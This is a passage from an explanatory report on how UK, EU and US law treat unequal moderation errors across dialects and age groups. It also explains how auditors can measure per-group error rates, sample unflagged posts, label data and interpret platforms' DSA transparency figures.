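Public authorities have a further duty to consider equality in their work. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The duty applies to Ofcom but not to private platforms, so a community could challenge Ofcom if it adopted a Code on text classifiers without considering how the classifiers perform on different groups' speech.

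### Language as a protected ground in the EU

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists, which include language, age, ethnic or social origin, and membership of a national minority. A Moroccan Arabic speaker in Belgium can therefore complain of language discrimination without proving that the gap follows ethnic lines. A German teenager can complain of age discrimination, because Article 21 has no equivalent of section 28. A Hungarian speaker in Slovakia can also cite membership of a national minority. Migrants are less able to use this argument because their communities often lack that recognition. If a platform objects that a dialect or slang is not a "language", the complainant can rely on the words "such as" to argue that it is a similar ground.

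The Charter, including Article 21, is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. But the Digital Services Act requires platforms to have due regard to Charter rights when they enforce their terms, so Article 21 helps define the Act's vague terms "objective" and "proportionate". A platform that ignores a known gap in moderation between languages has disregarded language, a ground that Article 21 names. However, "due regard" is weaker than a ban on discrimination, so a platform may well comply even if some of the gap remains.

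A complainant could also argue that Article 21 binds the platform directly. In *Egenberger* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice applied the article's ban on religious discrimination in a dispute between a job applicant and a church employer. The complainant's argument is doubtful, however, because EU legislation already prohibited religious discrimination at work, and no comparable legislation covers language discrimination in services.

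EU law gives firmer protection against ethnic discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 requires member states to prohibit indirect discrimination by ethnic origin in services, and national laws made under it bind companies. The EU Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a single criterion, in that case country of birth, does not establish ethnic origin. Language is one relevant factor among several, so a dialect speaker relying on the directive is in much the same position as in Britain.

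### Newman v. Google and proof of intent

American law is much less favourable because the main federal claim requires proof that the company meant to discriminate. In June 2020, Kimberly Carleste Newman and other African American and Hispanic video creators brought a proposed class action against YouTube and its parent, Google. According to MediaPost, a trade publication, they alleged that YouTube suppressed or stopped paying for videos with titles such as "black lives matter" and "racism". They claimed that YouTube collected information about creators' race for advertisers and that its moderation algorithm had incorporated it.

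The creators sued YouTube under the First Amendment and Section 1981, an 1866 federal statute that gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens. Their other claims included false advertising and breach of contract. Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the case in June 2021. The First Amendment claim failed because YouTube is not part of the government, and the Section 1981 claim failed because the creators had not alleged intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats YouTube Users' Suit Alleging Racial Discrimination* (2021) reports that Koh also rejected the false-advertising claim, partly because YouTube's statements about restricted videos were not commercial advertising.

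After two more dismissals in 2022, the case depended mainly on a sentence in YouTube's Community Guidelines promising to apply them "to everyone equally" whatever the creator's background. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint* (2023), Judge Vince Chhabria held that this could be an enforceable promise. He also called it plausible that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race, but found that the creators had not presented facts suggesting it had discriminated against them.

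Their main evidence was a chart comparing 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones, supposedly by white users. Corporations had posted 26 of the 58. Many pairs had little in common. One matched a discussion of the casting of *The Little Mermaid* with a man playing a holiday-themed video game. A few pairs were comparable, including graphic Halloween make-up tutorials, but the chart did not show how YouTube treated the same users' other videos, so the differences might have been random errors. YouTube had not promised an infallible algorithm, and it had restricted several of the videos before it added the promise at issue in late 2021.

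The creators also alleged that at a 2017 meeting, YouTube staff had admitted that the platform's tools discriminated. Google denied this. Chhabria considered the allegations vague and too old to show much about the current algorithm. He dismissed the case for good on 17 August 2023. He ordered both sides to keep the videos available until any appeal had finished, so anyone relying on the ruling should check its later history.

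The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly* that the same law firm had sued YouTube on behalf of both conservatives and LGBTQ creators, and he argues that a platform cannot discriminate against every group of users at once. That is true, but a classifier can easily be less accurate for several groups than for everyone else, and only error rates for each group would show whether it is.

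Most claims under Section 1981 would fail even with excellent figures. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that the statute reaches only purposeful discrimination, and in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) that the claimant must show that race made the difference to the outcome. An error rate four times higher for African-American English does not prove purpose. Even showing that the company knew about the gap may not be enough. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about sex discrimination, the Court distinguished acting "because of" a harmful effect from acting "in spite of" it. A company that keeps a biased classifier because retraining is expensive looks like the latter. In Britain, the company would have to justify the practice if a claimant produced the same figures.

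*Newman* did not involve a claim about dialect, and a contract claim of that kind might be even harder to win. The creators said YouTube treated similar videos differently because of who made them. A classifier that misclassifies "finna" treats the word the same way whoever writes it, so a platform could say it had kept a promise to ignore identity. A promise to moderate every language equally well would better support a claim.

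### Accuracy and fairness in data protection

Data-protection law can help users whose posts are wrongly removed, because a post linked to an account is usually personal information. The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, requires organisations to process such information fairly and keep it accurate. The main regulatory advice for platforms is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)'s *Content moderation and data protection* (2024). The ICO became the Information Commission, with the same powers, on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

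The accuracy principle concerns the facts an organisation records about a person. The ICO's *How do we ensure the accuracy of personal information?* gives the example of a platform that records a violation on a user's account. The platform must take reasonable steps to ensure the record is right, and to correct or erase it if the user wins an appeal. If a platform discovers that its classifier has been misclassifying posts in a dialect, reasonable steps arguably include checking the violations recorded against the dialect's other speakers, whether or not they appealed.

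In data-protection law, a classifier's error rate is mainly a matter of fairness. The ICO's *How do we make sure our use of personal information is fair?* says platforms "must" ensure that their moderation systems perform accurately and produce unbiased, consistent outputs. Any technology they use must be "sufficiently statistically accurate" and avoid discrimination, and they "should" check it regularly for accuracy and bias. In ICO guidance, "must" refers to a legal requirement, and "should" refers to what the ICO expects unless a platform can comply another way.

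On the ICO's reading, the fairness principle is the closest UK law comes to requiring accurate moderation. It is better for dialect speakers than Ofcom's Codes because a platform has to compare groups to check for bias, whereas the Codes let a provider set one accuracy target for everyone. It also has no age limit, so the 17-year-old excluded by section 28 can rely on it. But the ICO sets no figure for "sufficiently", does not mention dialects, and cannot bind the courts with its interpretation. Its guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed parts of the law, although the Act kept the fairness and accuracy principles.

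A platform can test for racial bias by comparing dialects, without recording anyone's ethnicity. If a test does require this sensitive information, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use it to monitor equality of treatment, subject to conditions.

The fairness principle in data-protection law offers less to people whom moderation fails to protect, because it governs how a platform uses a person's information. Someone targeted by a threat that moderation missed is complaining that the platform did too little with the sender's information.

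### Rules on automated decisions

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the law authorised them, a contract required them or the person gave explicit consent. The 2025 Act replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies may now generally make such decisions, provided they inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive information, including information that reveals ethnic origin. While the Act was still a bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it would remove an existing right from people subject to other decisions.

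The ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* still describes the old Article 22, but its examples remain useful because the new articles keep the tests of human involvement and significant effect. A system that deletes all content scoring above a set threshold, with no human involved, makes solely automated decisions. Deleting a video has a significant effect if its creator depends on videos for income, but deleting one tweet about a phone battery almost certainly does not. These safeguards will therefore mostly help people who earn money on a platform or lose an important account.

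The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), would help more users. It notes that a decision with little effect on most people can be significant for a child. If a company cannot reliably tell whom a decision will seriously affect, it should apply the safeguards to everyone. Human involvement counts only if a suitably trained person considers the relevant factors and can change the outcome before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough. A reviewer who approves the classifier's score because he cannot read Moroccan Arabic would arguably fail that test. The ICO had not finalised the guidance by 13 November, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming.

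The EU has kept the original Article 22. In October 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of about €825 million against Uber for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Because the case concerned drivers' income, it is most relevant to creators who lose accounts they rely on for income.

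EU law may also help such a creator find out what went wrong. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes a February 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the authority or court and cannot just refuse to answer. The creator might learn that a classifier made the decision and what it took into account, but the company need not disclose error rates for the creator's dialect.

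## How to measure unequal moderation errors

Most of the legal arguments so far are much stronger when supported by separate error rates for the community and for other users. An advocacy group can use these rates to persuade Ofcom or the European Commission that a platform's risk assessment missed a problem, and a claimant under the Equality Act can use them to shift the burden of proof. To measure the rates, an auditor collects posts from both groups, asks people who know each group's way of speaking to decide which posts are harmful, runs the platform's system on the same posts, and compares how often it errs for each group. A careless choice at any step can hide a real difference in error rates or create a false one.

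### The error rates

Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on 2,000 posts in standard speech and 2,000 in a dialect, with 200 harmful posts in each set. The numbers are invented, and on most platforms harmful posts are much rarer. In standard speech the classifier catches 160 harmful posts and wrongly flags 54 acceptable ones. In the dialect it catches 100 and wrongly flags 126. The auditor can calculate five measures:

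- false negative rate = harmful posts missed ÷ all harmful posts
- false positive rate = acceptable posts flagged ÷ all acceptable posts
- recall = harmful posts caught ÷ all harmful posts
- precision = harmful posts caught ÷ all posts flagged
- accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all posts

| Measure | Standard speech | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% |
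| False positive rate | 54 ÷ 1,800 = 3% | 126 ÷ 1,800 = 7% |
| Recall | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% |
| Precision | 160 ÷ 214 = 74.8% | 100 ÷ 226 = 44.2% |
| Accuracy | 1,906 ÷ 2,000 = 95.3% | 1,774 ÷ 2,000 = 88.7% |

Accuracy is the least useful of these. In the example for Ofcom's Codes, the classifier misses half the harmful dialect posts but is still right on 88.7% of dialect posts. If the dialect makes up 5% of traffic, accuracy for the whole platform is 0.95 × 95.3% + 0.05 × 88.7%, or about 95%. Wei found the same weakness in a simple keyword filter tested on about 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

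Ofcom's proposed measures for accrediting detection tools include accuracy, the false negative rate and the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the example, F1 is 0.77 for standard speech and 0.47 for the dialect. These scores show that the classifier performs worse on the dialect, but not whether it deletes too much or misses too much, so a complaint about either error needs the rate for that error.

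Precision also depends on the share of harmful posts in the test set. With the dialect error rates above, precision would be 88% if half the posts were harmful and below 7% if 1% were. A supplier can therefore make a tool look more precise by testing it on a set with a high share of harmful posts. According to Ofcom's *Annex 7 summary of consultation responses*, the National Crime Agency recommended that test sets for accreditation have an explicit ratio of benign to illegal content.

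### Defining the community and the harm

The auditor should define both groups of posts narrowly enough that another auditor would choose much the same ones. "Public comments in Moroccan Arabic by UK users" is a workable definition, but "Arabic content" is too broad. The comparison posts should resemble the dialect posts in everything except language. If the dialect posts come from political arguments and the comparison posts from cookery videos, the gap in error rates may be due to the topic.

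Auditors should define harm by the rule the platform is supposed to apply. An auditor who defines hate speech more broadly than the platform does will count as misses some posts that the platform meant to allow. Wei points out that a platform's own terms are easier to test against than the criminal law, because the platform has already turned its terms into working instructions. To test for illegal content, someone first has to turn the legal definition into guidelines that people without legal training can apply.

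The dialect posts are hard to pick out because many short sentences belong to several dialects. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, give a translation of "Where is the station?" that is identical in twelve countries' dialects. They trained an identifier on tweets labelled by location, and it matched the recorded country for only about 51% of a test set covering 18 countries. But native speakers of seven dialects checked 490 of its apparent errors and found that about 66% were not errors, because the sentence was also valid in the predicted dialect.

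An unreliable dialect identifier tends to make the gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose three in ten posts in the "dialect" sample are actually standard speech, and harmful posts are equally common among the dialect and standard posts. The measured false negative rate for the dialect then falls from 50% to 41%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. But an identifier that selects only posts full of dialect words can exaggerate the gap, because most speakers mix the dialect with standard speech.

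Speakers can identify a post's dialect better than software can. The auditor can collect posts from pages and groups where the community gathers, then ask the labellers to confirm the dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga did this for their YouTube comments and dropped 739 that fewer than two of three annotators recognised as their own dialect. *NADI 2024* (2024), a competition for dialect-identification systems, let a sentence belong to more than one dialect. Its organisers recruited three native speakers from each of ten countries and asked them whether each of 1,120 tweets was valid in a dialect of their country.

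Dialect is also different from ethnicity. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which introduced a widely used identifier for African-American English, notes that not all African Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) explains that the identifier learned which words were typical of neighbourhoods with particular populations, so the tweets it labels "black-aligned" may have white authors. A gap measured with this identifier is evidence about a dialect, and an Equality Act claimant would still need a comparison between ethnic groups.

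### Sampling posts that the platform left alone

An auditor can estimate precision from a random sample of flagged posts, but not the false negative rate, because the sample excludes the posts the platform missed. User reports are not enough either, since many people who see abuse never report it. The auditor therefore has to sample unflagged posts too, which is the expensive part of the audit.

Measuring these errors is expensive because harmful posts are rare. Wei calculates that to estimate a rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, an auditor must label about 9,500 randomly chosen posts, and about 96,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Few communities could afford to label that many, and speakers of some small dialects may not write enough posts.

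Stratified sampling reduces the work. The auditor uses a program to sort unflagged posts by how likely they are to be harmful, labels a random sample from each band, and weights each result by the size of its band. Suppose a platform carries 100,000 posts in a dialect in one month:

| Band | Posts | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 240 | 1,200 |
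| Unflagged, higher score | 8,000 | 500 | 50 | 800 |
| Unflagged, lower score | 90,000 | 500 | 1 | 180 |

The platform missed an estimated 980 of 2,180 harmful posts, a false negative rate of 45%. Without the weights, an auditor would divide 51 by 291 and report 17.5%. The lowest band also needs more labels, because finding one harmful post in 500 is consistent with anything from a handful to about 1,000 harmful posts in the whole band. At the upper end, the platform would be missing about 60% of harmful posts.

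Even if the sorting program is bad at the dialect, the estimate is not biased, because people decide which sampled posts are harmful and every post has a known chance of selection. A bad program only makes the estimate less precise for the same amount of work. In Wei's tests on six Reddit forums, stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

Large platforms can do this routinely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run at Pinterest for more than a year. It draws one sample a day, uses risk scores only to guide the selection, and breaks the results down by segments such as the viewer's country. The same method could break results down by language or dialect, given a reliable way to identify them and probably a larger sample.

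Pinterest counts views, so a harmful post that a million people saw weighs more than one that nobody saw. This works well for missed abuse, where the damage depends on the audience, but poorly for wrongful removals, because a post that the platform deletes within seconds has hardly any views. Auditors should measure wrongful removals by counting posts or authors.

### Real, constructed and translated posts

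An auditor without access to enough real posts can write test posts or have a language model generate them. This avoids handling people's data and can cover rare harms, such as threats with a particular slang word. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of more than 5,000 examples built this way for Singapore. The team started from unsafe web content, expanded it with language models, had several models vote on the labels, and translated the results into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, with human checks on the translations. A constructed set can show that a tool fails on certain kinds of sentence, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because nobody knows how common those sentences are.

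Translating an English test set is cheaper and lets the auditor compare performance on the same threat in two languages, as *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) does for 11 languages. But a translated set contains only the kinds of harm that someone thought of in English, so it can miss an insult that depends on a local political party. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models, adds 25 types of harm for each country, based on local institutions, platforms and laws.

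Keleg and Magdy warn that translated dialect sentences may keep the grammar and vocabulary of the source and seem unnatural to native speakers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) adds that English names left in translated text create an artificial mixture of languages. A classifier could do well on such sentences because they resemble the formal text in its training data, and then fail on what people write. Translated posts are therefore a reasonable supplement to real ones, but they give a regulator only weak evidence that a tool works in a dialect.

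### Labelling by people who know the speech

At least three speakers of the variety should label each post without seeing the classifier's decision. They should apply the same rule as the people who label posts in the standard variety, and each group should have examples in its own variety.

Labellers who don't know the dialect can hide a gap in error rates. In the worked example, suppose they misread the same words that trigger the classifier, and wrongly mark half of its 126 false positives as harmful. The sample now appears to contain 263 harmful posts, of which the classifier caught 163. With no change to the classifier, the measured false positive rate falls from 7% to 3.6%, close to the 3% for standard speech, and the measured false negative rate falls from 50% to 38%.

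Bazaid and Zubiaga checked their annotators in two ways that an auditor can copy. They hid 450 comments that had a clear answer among the others, and each annotator got between 95.3% and 100% of these right. They also showed the annotators 96 comments a second time, and on average the annotators repeated their earlier judgement 93.4% of the time.

Even careful native speakers disagree about whether a comment is sexist. The three annotators for each dialect were split on 34% of comments, and one of the Moroccan annotators labelled 33% of the comments sexist while another labelled 55%. The auditor should keep every individual label and calculate the gap twice, once using the majority label and once using only the posts on which everyone agreed. If the gap appears only on disputed posts, the platform can argue that the classifier's decisions reflect one reasonable reading of them. The platform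 will find it much harder to defend a gap that persists on the unanimous posts.

Language models can label posts far more cheaply. At Pinterest they cut labelling costs by more than a factor of ten, and the company checks their labels against specialists' decisions. But when harmful content is rare, even a low error rate can badly distort the results. If 0.1% of content is harmful and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content as harmful, about half of the items it marks as harmful are acceptable. If it makes this mistake more often in a dialect, moderation will also seem to miss more harmful posts in that dialect than it really does. An auditor who uses a model should therefore measure its error rates separately for each language variety by comparing its labels with those of native speakers.

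Labellers of youth speech need to know how teenagers currently use a phrase, but an auditor can't simply ask fourteen-year-olds to read large amounts of abuse. One solution is to ask teenagers what particular phrases and emoji mean in harmless examples, and to give their answers to adult labellers.

The labels and test posts also become outdated. Slang can change within months, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that outdated detection methods miss new abuse and flag harmless language. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 older language models and found that a model's ranking on four fixed hate-speech test sets did not reliably predict its ranking on posts sorted by year. A platform that cites a two-year-old test set therefore shows little about how its classifier handles current slang. An audit of youth speech should use recent posts,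 label them within weeks and record the dates.

### Running the system that users face

The auditor should run the deployed system at the threshold the platform uses, and record the version and date. The test should also include the steps around the classifier, such as language identification and human review.

Outsiders often test a public model instead, because anyone can send it posts and read the scores. Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial moderation services this way. Such tests give good evidence about those services and show which kinds of error are common. But a platform may have retrained the model on its own data, chosen a different threshold or added human review, so it can fairly object that the test measured a different system. This objection doesn't apply if the platform uses the tested service without such changes, so a complainant should ask the platform which tool it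 uses.

Outsiders can also study the platform itself, but they mostly see what it left up. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), on audits under the Digital Services Act, stresses that deleted posts matter for judging how a platform has adapted its moderation. Incomplete records of removed comments limited Wei's study of Reddit, because Wei had to assume that every removal was correct. Wei could therefore conclude that moderators of the politics forum had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks, but could not estimate how many harmless comments they had deleted.

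An advocacy group could post harmless dialect sentences and record which ones the platform removes. This measures false positives, although the platform may treat new accounts with more suspicion than established ones. The method is unsuitable for measuring missed threats, because the group would have to publish threats.

Only data from the platform can settle most of these points. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. A regulator can demand more, and a court can order disclosure. The evidence may still come from the company's own tests. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom preferred audits for accrediting these tools and rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns.

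### Comparing the rates

Another sample of posts would have given slightly different numbers, so each gap needs a confidence interval. For two simple random samples, the 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts behind them. For the false negative rates, n is the 200 harmful posts in each group, not the 2,000 posts in the whole sample:

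0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.30 ± 0.089

The 30-point gap in false negative rates has an interval of about 21 to 39 points. The 4-point gap in false positive rates has a narrower interval, about 2.6 to 5.4 points, because it rests on 1,800 acceptable posts in each group. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain either gap. With only 20 harmful posts in each group, the same 30-point gap would have an interval of roughly 2 to 58 points, which would be a reason to collect more posts but hardly enough to accuse a company.

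The formula understates the uncertainty if a few people wrote many of the posts, because fifty misses from one abusive account are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. An auditor can allow for this by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples at random from the existing one, recalculating the gap each time and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of results. The auditor should draw authors rather than individual posts, and include all the sampled posts by each author drawn. If the original sample was stratified, the auditor should also draw within each band and apply the weights each time.

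An auditor who tests 20 dialects should expect about one 95% interval to exclude zero by chance even if the classifier treats them all equally, so a surprising result for one dialect should be checked on a second sample. The intervals also don't account for mislabeled posts or misidentified dialects, so a narrow interval doesn't make a gap reliable if the people who labeled the posts couldn't read them.

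The auditor should decide before testing how large a gap matters. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* recommends that organisations set tolerances for differences in performance, procedures for investigating them, and limits beyond which they stop using the system, but it suggests no numbers. A platform is in a better position if it set its tolerance before the test than if it finds a 30-point gap and then calls it acceptable.

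### Which error should be equal

The most relevant measure depends on the complaint. People who receive threats in a dialect need the false negative rate, and people whose harmless posts are removed need the false positive rate. Precision matters most when a flag leads directly to a sanction, because it is then the share of sanctions that are deserved. An auditor should publish all three, since a platform can easily equalise one across communities while making another worse.

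A platform may reply that unequal errors are mathematically unavoidable, based on a result about calibration. A classifier is calibrated if a score means the same thing in every group, so that 90% of posts scored 0.9 are harmful whichever dialect they are in. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved that calibration generally conflicts with equal errors when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of harmful posts.

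The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, H the average score of its harmful posts and A the average score of its acceptable ones. In a calibrated classifier, the average score of all the group's posts equals p, so

p = pH + (1 − p)A, or A ÷ (1 − H) = p ÷ (1 − p)

If the classifier treats harmful posts from the two groups alike on average, and does the same for acceptable posts, then H and A are the same for both groups, and so is the left side of the second equation. But with base rates of 10% and 20%, the right side is 1/9 for one group and 1/4 for the other. Both equations can hold only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect, with H = 1 and A = 0.

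Equal error rates can similarly conflict with equal precision when a classifier makes decisions at a threshold. Suppose only 100 of 2,000 posts in another dialect are harmful, and the classifier has the same error rates there as for standard speech. It catches 80 harmful posts and wrongly flags 57 acceptable ones, so its precision is 58%, compared with 75% for standard speech. People who post in that dialect would face more undeserved sanctions for each deserved one.

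*Inherent Trade-Offs* does not justify the gap in the worked example. Both groups have a base rate of 10%, so the mathematics does not require their false negative rates to differ. A platform that uses the trade-off to justify a gap should have to show that the base rates differ, using labels from people who know the dialect, and that the difference is large enough to account for the gap.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that even when base rates differ, a designer can keep the scores calibrated and equalise the error rates of the final decisions by imposing the two requirements separately. In moderation, this might mean setting a different threshold for each dialect, and so treating two posts differently even though they are equally likely to be harmful.

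Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that equal error rates are the right goal. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, partly because a calibrated tool must produce unequal rates when base rates differ. This is a good reason not to treat every gap as proof of unfairness. It has less force when a classifier has higher rates of both kinds of error for one group despite equal base rates. The most likely explanation is then that the classifier interprets that group's speech less accurately.

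### Finding the cause and testing again

The pattern of errors is the first clue to their cause. If a dialect has more errors of one kind and fewer of the other, the threshold may be the cause. More errors of both kinds, as in the worked example, suggest that the classifier or an earlier step is handling the dialect badly.

To find the faulty step, the auditor can follow the same posts through the system. Suppose human reviewers check everything the classifier flags and restore 40 of the 54 acceptable standard posts but only 30 of the 126 acceptable dialect posts. This leaves 14 of 1,800 acceptable standard posts (0.8%) and 96 of 1,800 acceptable dialect posts (5.3%) wrongly removed. The classifier flagged acceptable dialect posts a little over twice as often, but the final rate of wrongful removal is nearly seven times as high, so better reviewers would help this community sooner than a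 new classifier would.

Swapping single words can locate a fault inside the classifier. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one word was replaced with a new word of the same meaning. Six models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs. An auditor could replace "finna" with "about to" in harmless posts and count how often the flag disappears. A speaker of the dialect should check each pair, because a swap that changes the tone may also change the correct classification.

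After the platform makes a change, the auditor should repeat the test with the same definitions and new posts. Posts from the first test are unsuitable if engineers used them to retrain the classifier, because it may have learned little beyond those examples. The auditor should compare each group's error rates before and after the change, as well as the gap between groups, because a platform can also close the gap by making more errors on standard speech.

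### Privacy

An auditor comparing dialects does not need to record anyone's ethnicity, so they can remove names and account details and ask speakers of the dialect which posts are written in it. This is less intrusive than guessing each writer's ethnicity, and usually more accurate. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021) used dialect to identify African-American users and acknowledged that this was likely to cause errors.

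A discrimination claim may still require a comparison between ethnic groups. UK law gives special protection to information that reveals ethnic origin, which it classes as "special category data". The ICO says a deliberate inference of someone's ethnicity counts as such data even if the inference is wrong. A company that guesses ethnicity from speech therefore takes on the legal duties for sensitive information that may be false. A leaked list of people a platform believes to be Moroccan could also harm them, whether or not the guesses are right.

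The ICO accepts that organisations can sometimes process this data to monitor equality of treatment or for research. The equality condition does not cover using the data for decisions about particular people, so a platform could not rely on it to set each user's threshold by inferred ethnicity.

*Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* inserted in July 2026, lets companies process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It covers systems that are not high-risk, so it can apply to moderation classifiers. A company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. A platform could hardly justify using users' ethnicity to find a dialect gap if labelled posts without names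 would reveal the gap. Nor could it rely on Article 4a to give ethnicity data to an outside auditor. The article expressly creates no duty to test for bias.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compare groups without assigning individuals to them. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had volunteered their race or ethnicity. LinkedIn estimates probabilities for the rest from surnames and locations, so a member with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a person in that group's average. One team holds the estimates and another holds the results of the system under test. The teams combine the two datasets in encrypted form, decrypt only the totals and delete the individual data.

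LinkedIn uses this method for its ranking systems, and a social media platform could adapt it to measure moderation errors. But it relies on US census tables and real surnames, and many social media accounts have neither a real name nor a reliable location. It protects people's privacy, but its estimates can still be wrong. Before relying on them, a platform should check them against users who have volunteered their ethnicity, though these volunteers may differ from other users.

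Age is easier to test for in one respect, because the ICO says testing for discrimination by age does not involve special category data. Guessing age from slang is still a poor method, because adults use teenage slang and the sample would miss teenagers who write formally, along with any moderation errors affecting their posts. The ages users gave at sign-up are imperfect but less likely to distort the result, since they do not depend on the speech being tested. An outside auditor could instead recruit teenagers who agree, with a parent's consent where necessary, to donate their own posts and removal notices. Messages from friends would need to be left out unless those friends had also agreed.

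## What platforms and their statutory auditors report by language

A community that cannot pay for its own audit can start with the figures that very large platforms publish under the Digital Services Act. The figures cover moderators and automated tools in the official EU languages, and a company will find it hard to dispute its own numbers. But platforms measure accuracy in incompatible ways, and an auditor can approve the figures without checking any moderation decisions.

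### The first reports on the common template

Platforms used to choose their own file formats, labels and categories. They now fill in one machine-readable template, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents as a way to compare them easily. According to Kieran Maynard, who built a dashboard from the first reports of 33 services, one part of the template covers the accuracy, precision and recall of automated tools in each language, and another covers the number of moderators in each language. The Act itself requires only "indicators" of accuracy. The template improves on this by including recall, which should show how much harmful content a tool misses.

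*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports from eight social media platforms, which cover July to December 2025. The instructions call for all three measures in all 24 official EU languages, and only Facebook and Instagram complied. LinkedIn covered 22 languages, although the paper elsewhere describes its figures as broken down by country. X covered seven languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave only overall figures.

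Snapchat said that it generally does not track the language of posts, or cannot because of the type of content, so it used countries as a proxy. Country is a poor proxy for language because a figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French, German and every migrant language, and a figure for Malta combines Maltese and English.

The overall results look excellent apart from a few values for recall:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful posts |
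|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The platforms did not report the last column. It follows from the other three if a platform calculated them all on one set of posts:

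share of harmful posts = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Dividing the number of errors per post by the number of errors per harmful post gives the share of posts that are harmful. For TikTok this is 0.082 ÷ 0.085, or about 96%. The share of ordinary TikTok posts that break its rules is obviously not 96%, so TikTok must have measured something else.

According to Social Media Today, a trade publication, TikTok said that automated systems had acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". These percentages exactly match TikTok's recall and precision figures. TikTok's "recall" therefore seems to be the share of the violating content it found that software handled without human review. A threat in Maltese that neither software nor a moderator noticed would not lower that figure.

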